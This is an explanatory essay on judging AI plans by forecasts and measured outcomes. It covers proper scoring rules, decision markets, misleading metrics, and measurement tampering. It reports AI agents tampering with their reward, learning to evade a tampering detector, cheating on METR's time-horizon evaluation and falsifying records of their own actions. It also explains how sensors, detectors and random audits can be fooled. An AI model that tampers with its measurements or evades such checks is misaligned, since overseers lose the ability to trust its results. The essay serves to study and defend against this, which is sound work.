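Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a plan a 90% chance of success scores 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Suppose ten plans run and eight succeed:

| Forecasts | Average Brier score |
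|---|---|
| 50% for every plan | 0.25 |
| 95% for every plan | 0.18 |
| 80% for every plan | 0.16 |
| 95% for the eight successes, 20% for the two failures | 0.01 |

The third forecaster is right about the overall success rate, but the fourth can tell the plans apart, which is much more useful to a reviewer.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes a plan has a 70% chance of success can expect a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 90% and 0.30 from saying 100%. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives another common example, a score based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

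By the standard used earlier, it takes about 36 results to detect a forecaster who says 80% when the plans succeed 60% of the time. The plans can all be different, so a reviewer can collect results much faster than by repeating one plan. Written forecasts also protect against hindsight bias. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Afterwards, when they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

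A good record with easy plans doesn't show that a forecaster can judge hard ones. A planner that forecasts the results of its own plans could also get a perfect Brier score by proposing plans that are certain to fail and predicting that they will fail. The reviewer therefore needs to reward good results as well as accurate forecasts, or use a separate forecaster.

Helzner suggests another test that doesn't need results. A reviewer can check whether a system combines probabilities and preferences consistently, for example by varying the odds or stakes and seeing whether its choices change as they should. If the water planner recommends the new chemical just as strongly when the risk of corrosion rises from 1% to 10%, something is wrong with how it decides. A planner could pass this test with badly mistaken probabilities, so the test complements scoring but can't replace it.

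### When forecasts influence what happens

Reviewers mostly want forecasts so that they can choose between plans. But only the chosen plan produces a result, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others.

Suppose an adviser thinks treatment A has a 60% chance of working and treatment B a 10% chance. The board will choose the treatment with the higher forecast and give the adviser a Brier score, where lower is better, for that forecast alone. If the adviser is honest, the board picks A and the adviser's expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the adviser instead says A has a 5% chance and reports B honestly, the board picks B and the expected score is 0.09. The adviser gets a better score by steering the board towards a treatment with a 90% chance of failing, because its outcome is easier to predict.

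Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in decision markets, where traders bet on what would happen under each possible action and the decision maker uses the prices to choose. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that no scoring rule always gives traders a reason to be truthful if the decision maker always chooses the action with the best forecast. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes the underlying model, by Chen and Kash, in which an expert forecasts the results of several actions but only one action is taken.

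The solution is to choose partly at random and to give unlikely choices more weight in the scoring. Suppose the board takes the treatment with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. It then divides the Brier score by the probability of the choice it made. Each treatment now contributes its full expected score, because the chance of choosing it cancels out:

0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.33

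If the adviser claims that A has a 5% chance, the expected score of the forecast for A rises from 0.24 to 0.54, and the total rises to about 0.63. The adviser now does best by reporting honestly and can't improve the score by changing which treatment the board picks.

*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates a 2011 theorem by Chen and colleagues that a decision market is strictly proper if and only if it chooses at random and every action has some chance of being chosen. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets*, forecasters don't need to know the exact chances, as long as they trust that none of them is zero.

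The board would lose little by occasionally trying a harmless treatment that it expects to be slightly worse, and it would also learn about the plans it refuses. To learn about dangerous plans in the same way, it would have to be willing to carry out something that it believes might poison the city. If it gave such a plan a 1 in 1,000 chance of being carried out at each of 1,000 decisions, it would have about a 63% chance of carrying out at least one.

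Making the chance smaller doesn't solve the problem. With one chance in a million, the board would have to multiply the adviser's score by a million whenever it chose the dangerous plan. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small probabilities make rewards vary widely and expose the decision maker to large worst-case losses. The adviser might also doubt that the board would keep its promise. If the dangerous plan came up, the board would have every reason to cancel it, and an adviser who expects that has no reason to be honest about the plan.

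The theorem doesn't apply to every arrangement. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* describes one in which experts report at the same time, without seeing the reports that will be used to judge them. Each expert is unsure what the others will say and so thinks every action has some chance of being chosen, which means the decision maker doesn't need to randomise. But this wouldn't help with a plan so dangerous that every expert knows the board will refuse it.

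The theorem is also about incentives, so it doesn't imply that forecasts about dangerous plans are false. An adviser may be honest for other reasons, or have a good record on similar plans that were safe to run. A reviewer who relies on that record assumes the adviser is as honest and accurate about the dangerous plan as about the safe ones, and can't test this without running the plan.

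## Results that are mismeasured or manipulated

A score for a planner or a forecaster is only as good as the record of what happened. This is premise 5. The water board sees only laboratory readings, which can mislead it in three ways:

- Noise. Lead varies from tap to tap and from day to day, so any single sample may be high or low by chance.
- A badly chosen measure. The readings are accurate but don't measure what people drink. If the crew runs each tap for five minutes before filling the bottle, for example, it flushes away the water that stood in the lead pipe overnight.
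- Measurement tampering. The readings look good because the plan changed them. A planner that controls the waterworks might treat the water more heavily on sampling days.

Taking more samples reduces only the noise. If single samples have a standard deviation of 6 units, the average of n samples has a standard deviation of 6/√n, which is 1 unit for 36 samples and 0.1 for 3,600. If flushing the taps lowers the lead readings by 5 units, the average of 3,600 samples will still be 5 units too low, but the board will trust it more than an average of 36.

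The board could discover the flushing problem before the plan starts by comparing flushed and unflushed samples under the old treatment. Earlier records can't reveal tampering, because it begins with the plan. A planner rewarded for low readings may also adapt to the board's checks, for example by learning the new sampling days if the board changes them.

### A bug that raised revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug counted as a large improvement by those standards.

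People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become relatively more useful. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which earns more at first and then loses customers. To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

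Total queries on Bing depend on the number of users, the sessions per user and the queries per session, where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show whether people are leaving Bing. Queries per session may rise because people are struggling, or fall because they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend trying to increase sessions per user, since satisfied people come back more often. If a bug changes a typical user's month from 10 sessions of 2 queries each to 9 sessions of 2.5 queries each, total queries rise from 20 to 22.5, but the fall in sessions shows that something is wrong.

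The counts in the Bing experiment were accurate, so a larger experiment would have produced the same misleading result with more statistical confidence. Like the surrogate outcomes discussed earlier, the revenue figure was misleading because it left out the later loss of customers. Anyone who looked at the search results could see that they were bad, but if the change had made them only slightly worse, Bing might have approved it because it raised revenue.

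In another experiment in the same paper, extra code ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. This slowed the site slightly, yet recorded clicks went up. Websites often record a click by having the browser send a small message, and more of these messages arrive when the browser has more time to send them. The extra code probably provided that time, which unintentionally distorted the measurement because the count could rise without anybody clicking more.

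Kohavi and colleagues recommend continuously running tests in which both groups get the same version of the site. About 5% of these tests should show a significant difference by chance, and a much higher or lower share would suggest a fault in the measuring system. But such tests can't detect a fault that appears only when a particular change is running.

### The guarded vault

The slower page distorted the click count by accident. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what happens when an AI system searches for the plan that looks best on the instruments.

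In one thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A model predicts what the camera will show if the system takes a given sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video looks good. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some of these would produce a perfect video by swapping the diamond for a fake or interfering with the camera, and the people judging the videos can't tell them from sequences that keep the diamond safe.

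This is forecast-based review, but waiting for the real video wouldn't help, because it would look just as good as the predicted one. This can happen without any motive to deceive if the system searches through enough plans and chooses by how the video looks.

Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them, because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat them all. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

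They would rather use information already inside the prediction model. If the model correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after somebody has interfered with it, the model must represent the interference somewhere. Developers could train an added component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. But people can supply reliable answers only for simple cases, and two quite different reporters would get all of those right:

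- A direct translator reads the answer from the prediction model's own representation of events.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video.

The two give different answers only when the video would fool a person, and in those cases people can't provide correct answers for training. If people also make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator will score better because it reproduces those mistakes.

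### When the reward is part of the world

In most reinforcement learning experiments, the agent can't tamper with its reward, because it has no access to the program that calculates it. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption. They built a simulator at DeepMind without this assumption. It stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry like any other object. The researchers record the true reward separately and use it only to evaluate the agent.

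Judging AI plans by observed outcomes assumes that those outcomes are measured accurately, which will probably be false in many real uses of AI. For example, an AI system that manages an economy and is rewarded for good economic statistics might find ways to influence the surveys so that reported unemployment falls while real unemployment doesn't. An AI system that runs a trading firm whose assets are hard to value might make subtle changes to the program that calculates profit. The owners could expose this by regularly selling all the assets, but that would be expensive, so they would find out only after large losses.

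Kumar and colleagues also discuss what makes tampering more likely. A more capable agent has more ways to tamper, and the risk grows if the agent has to interact with whatever is measuring it. An AI system that moves objects around has little effect on the person scoring it, while one whose job is to talk to that person may influence the score with everything it says.

Some researchers admit that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that tampers with its instruments from one that merely fails to keep them working. The reading is wrong in both cases, but the difference matters when the reviewer adds another check, because an agent that is tampering may adapt to it.

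### Asking about a different action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a remedy for tampering. Like MONA, it rewards the agent for a supervisor's approval of each action. But at each step the agent independently selects two actions, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training uses only the supervisor's answer.

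Suppose useful work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever approval the agent receives at that step. If the agent asks about the action it takes, it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose it takes each action half the time, regardless of which action it asks about. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to the approval for either action, so the agent receives an average of 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about tampering, which preserves working's advantage of 1.

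In the main experiment, agents collected apples in a simulated building. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary, with the reward stored in blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
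| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |

A second version of the method used a different learning algorithm, and its agent tampered in 12% of episodes. The agent with a secure reward disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, though it had nothing to gain by it.

Training an agent against a tampering detector can teach the agent to evade it. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that had trained against it learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes.

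Asking about a separate action has a theoretical guarantee only if tampering raises the approval of every action equally. Persuading a supervisor that one type of plan is excellent would break this condition. The guarantee also requires a supervisor who can already tell which actions will turn out best. In the experiments, the approval came from a network trained with access to the true reward, so it was better than a weak reviewer could provide, as it also was in MONA's block-pushing task.

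### A benchmark for detecting tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tried to detect tampering from what a model represents internally. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and created four sets of texts, each paired with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred:

- Diamond in a vault. Short programs put a diamond in a list, and further code may remove it. The measurements are the greatest shine and hardness of anything in the list, and whether its printed description mentions a diamond.
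- Generated stories. GPT-4 wrote stories in which an AI system has to make a certain profit. The measurements are what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, telephoning the bank and studying the transactions.
- Text properties. Each example gives a text and a list of conditions, with changes that a model should make to the text if a condition holds. The task is to tell whether the last condition holds. The measurements are whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and references to films. The last condition calls for all three, but other conditions can lead to similar changes.
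- Function correctness. Each program comes with test cases, and the task is to tell whether the program is correct. A program that should add two numbers but doubles the first one will pass the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. This split imitates the situation of a developer who understands an AI system's early, simple behaviour but not what it does after further training. The difficult cases are fake successes, where every measurement is positive but the outcome didn't occur. The detectors had no labels showing which successes were fake.

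The simplest methods trained a model on the trusted examples alone, or trained it to predict the measurements and checked whether it was less confident about fake successes. The other methods began with a model trained to predict the measurements. One looked inside the model for signs that distinguish cases with conflicting measurements, on the theory that a conflict suggests a failed attempt to tamper. Another looked for successes that seemed unlike the trusted ones. A third removed the information about whether all the measurements were good, then looked for what else marked a trusted success. A fourth changed the training to make the model less likely to link signs of tampering with success.

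The researchers scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random real success above a random fake one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four methods beat the simple ones on the diamond programs. According to the paper's main text, none came close to a detector trained on the true answers, but according to its summary table, they did. Looking for signs of conflict worked best on the stories, though it was far from perfect, and it also beat the simple methods on text properties. Some of the simple methods did worse than guessing on the stories. On function correctness, the simple methods did better than the elaborate ones, but none did well.

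The researchers created these examples themselves instead of training an AI system to tamper. In two of the four sets, a failed tampering attempt leaves no strong evidence, which the researchers consider unrealistic. Real tampering might therefore be easier to detect than some of these cases. It might also be harder to detect, because these examples didn't come from a system rewarded in training for getting past a detector.

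### What later work has added

Several later detectors look for anything unusual inside the model rather than specifically for signs of tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault watched by a camera. Developers would first find out why the diamond keeps appearing on camera when nobody has tampered with anything, then check whether the same reason applies to a new plan. They wouldn't need to know how the tampering worked.

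In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this approach on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to answer correctly when certain names appeared in the question and to use a faulty rule when other names did. The detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers, then had to recognise when a model was using the faulty rule on hard questions.

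The best average score was 0.94, for Mistral 7B, but the same method scored 0.79 for the other model, Llama 3.1 8B. Detection was generally easier in arithmetic than in other subjects, where many scores for Llama were close to guessing. It had looked easier in an earlier version of the test that used only one name for each behaviour, apparently because the detectors were partly recognising the name. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked for every model and task, and they think high-stakes uses will probably need better ones.

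A detector that flags anything unusual may also flag the novel plans that make judging by results attractive. If a new treatment keeps lead low by an unfamiliar chemical process, for example, the readings are good for an abnormal reason even though nobody has tampered with them.

*MechELK* (2026) also tries to read out what a model represents, and reports finding the relevant knowledge inside language models in 78.3% of cases where their answers were wrong or evasive. This supports the assumption that a model can hold information that its answers don't reveal. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for the vault, where people can't check the plans. A reviewer relying on the method would also need to know how often it finds "knowledge" that is false.

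### A score that depends on how cheating is counted

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, encountered this problem in June while trying to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

METR counts it as cheating if a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

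| Detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours |

The lowest estimate has a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours, and the middle one has an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on four and fails the other four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success and 33% if the tester excludes those tasks. The first rule may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve the tasks without cheating. The second credits it with work it didn't do. When METR excluded such attempts, it had no data for several of its most informative long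 tasks. Long tasks were already scarce, since only five of the 228 in the suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Because the results were unreliable, METR relied partly on what it would have predicted without them.

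All of these estimates depend on the cheating METR detected. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A drop in detected tampering could therefore mean either that models tamper less or that they hide it better.

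In August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported for METR that agents taking an automatically scored test at OpenAI had tried to falsify the record of their own actions (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Reviewers who doubt a result often check such records, so the records need the same protection as the measurements.

### Independent and hidden measurements

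Measuring the result in several ways is a defence that works best when the measurements fail independently. If the water board has three independent checks that each miss a problem 10% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance that something makes all three miss the problem at once, perhaps because the same crew collects every sample, the total chance of missing it rises to about 5.1%. Adding a fourth check of the same kind would barely change this, while hiring a second crew might reduce it a lot.

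The people who check a result may also depend on those they are checking. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its June report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The board could also use a measurement that the planner can't affect. An outside laboratory might choose the homes after the treatment has started and keep the list secret. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a similar defence for the vault, installing extra sensors and keeping them out of the prediction model's training. The model might still infer where they are, either by detecting them or from how people placed sensors in the past. If it couldn't determine their locations, it could account for the sensors that people were likely to have installed.

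Secrecy is also hard to maintain if the planner's reward depends on the hidden measurement, because training will favour whatever raises that measurement, even if the planner never sees the list. The board can avoid this by using the secret samples only to decide whether the plan continues, although it will still leak some information each time it stops a plan.

Kumar and colleagues suggest treating isolation as a computer security problem, so that the agent's actions cannot reach the system that calculates its reward. This is practical for a program in a closed simulation, but much harder for a planner that manages the city's water, because the laboratory collects its samples from taps that are part of the system the planner manages.

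### Measuring again later

A later measurement can expose temporary tampering. If the planner treats the water heavily on sampling days, an inspector who cuts open a pipe a year later may still find corrosion. In REALab, moving one of the two blocks distorts only the next reading, while moving the other distorts every later reading. Repeating the measurement would reveal only the first kind of tampering.

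The Alignment Research Center describes several ways later checks on the vault could fail. The tampering may also affect the equipment used for those checks. If people ask another AI system to design an experiment that would reveal tampering, the experiment might involve tampering with the sensors and produce convincing evidence of a problem that didn't exist before. People could allow only experiments they understand, but those might be too simple to expose a sophisticated plan.

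People might instead treat a situation as suspicious if a short experiment can expose something wrong. In one invented example, tampering that takes 200 steps can be exposed by a 10-step experiment, while tampering that takes 1,100 steps requires a 100-step experiment. A reviewer using this test could therefore find the most thorough tampering the least suspicious. The Alignment Research Center says such failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Its most extreme case, an army of tiny machines that can fake the result of almost any experiment, is far from the problems a city's water board faces.

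### Random audits

Checking every result thoroughly is usually impractical, but a reviewer can audit some runs at random, finding out what really happened in each without relying on the recorded measurements. If a share s of a large number of runs is falsified and the reviewer audits n runs chosen at random, the chance of missing every falsified run is (1 − s)ⁿ.

If 2% of runs are falsified and an audit always recognises a falsified run, a reviewer who audits 100 runs has a 13% chance of finding no falsified runs, and one who audits 150 has a 5% chance. If each audit has only a 50% chance of recognising a falsified run, the chance of finding none in 150 audits rises to 22%, and the reviewer needs about 300 audits to bring it back to 5%.

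Auditing a small random sample of results can show that some are falsified, but it will miss most of them. If 100 of 5,000 runs are falsified, 150 random audits will find three on average and miss the other 97. If a planner falsifies only its most valuable result, the same number of audits has a 3% chance of catching it. The reviewer should therefore always audit the results with the highest stakes and choose randomly among the rest.

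The formula assumes that the planner can't predict which runs the reviewer will audit, that the evidence survives until the audit, and that the reviewer can recognise tampering.

A detector that is too weak to trust on its own can still greatly reduce the number of audits needed to find a falsified run. Suppose 200 of 10,000 runs are falsified, and the detector flags 80% of the falsified runs and 10% of the honest ones. It then flags 160 falsified runs and 980 honest ones, so about 14% of the flagged runs are falsified. If audits are perfect, auditing 20 randomly chosen flagged runs gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified run. Sampling from all 10,000 runs would take about 150 audits to reach the same chance. The reviewer should still audit some unflagged runs, since the detector may miss a whole type of tampering.

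Audits could also discourage tampering during training if the developer penalises what they find. Suppose an honest run earns an average reward of 0.5, a falsified one earns 1, and the developer audits 3% of runs perfectly. A falsified run that the audit catches earns a penalty of P. Tampering stops paying when

0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × P < 0.5

which means P has to be about 16 times the full reward. The REALab detector shows the danger in this. If the audits have a blind spot, the same penalty will train the planner to use it. Audits kept out of training don't have this problem, and they also give a fairer picture of how much tampering remains.

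### How much the reviewer still has to know

To find out whether the water is safe, the board needs somebody who understands taps, pipes and laboratory methods. That person needs a world model of the measurements but doesn't have to predict how the new chemical will behave over several months. Modeling the measurements is usually much simpler than modeling the plan, and the board can use the same expertise for every later proposal.

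This advantage shrinks as the plan gains more influence over the measurements. If the planner also schedules the sampling crews, the board has to consider how the schedule could affect the readings. If the planner writes the advice to residents, the board has to consider whether that advice will lead them to run their taps before a sample. For the AI system that manages an economy, almost every policy affects the firms and households that answer the surveys, so judging whether the statistics are sound takes much of the knowledge needed to judge the policies.

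A weak reviewer who could read the answer from the planner's own model would not need a strong world model of their own. Experiments so far suggest that this sometimes works on small models and artificial tasks, but nobody has shown that it works for a plan that people don't understand. Until somebody does, the safest course is to keep the planner away from the measuring instruments, which mostly requires knowing what the planner can reach. Even this takes some foresight about indirect effects, since the code that raised the click count seems to have affected the counter only by giving it more time.
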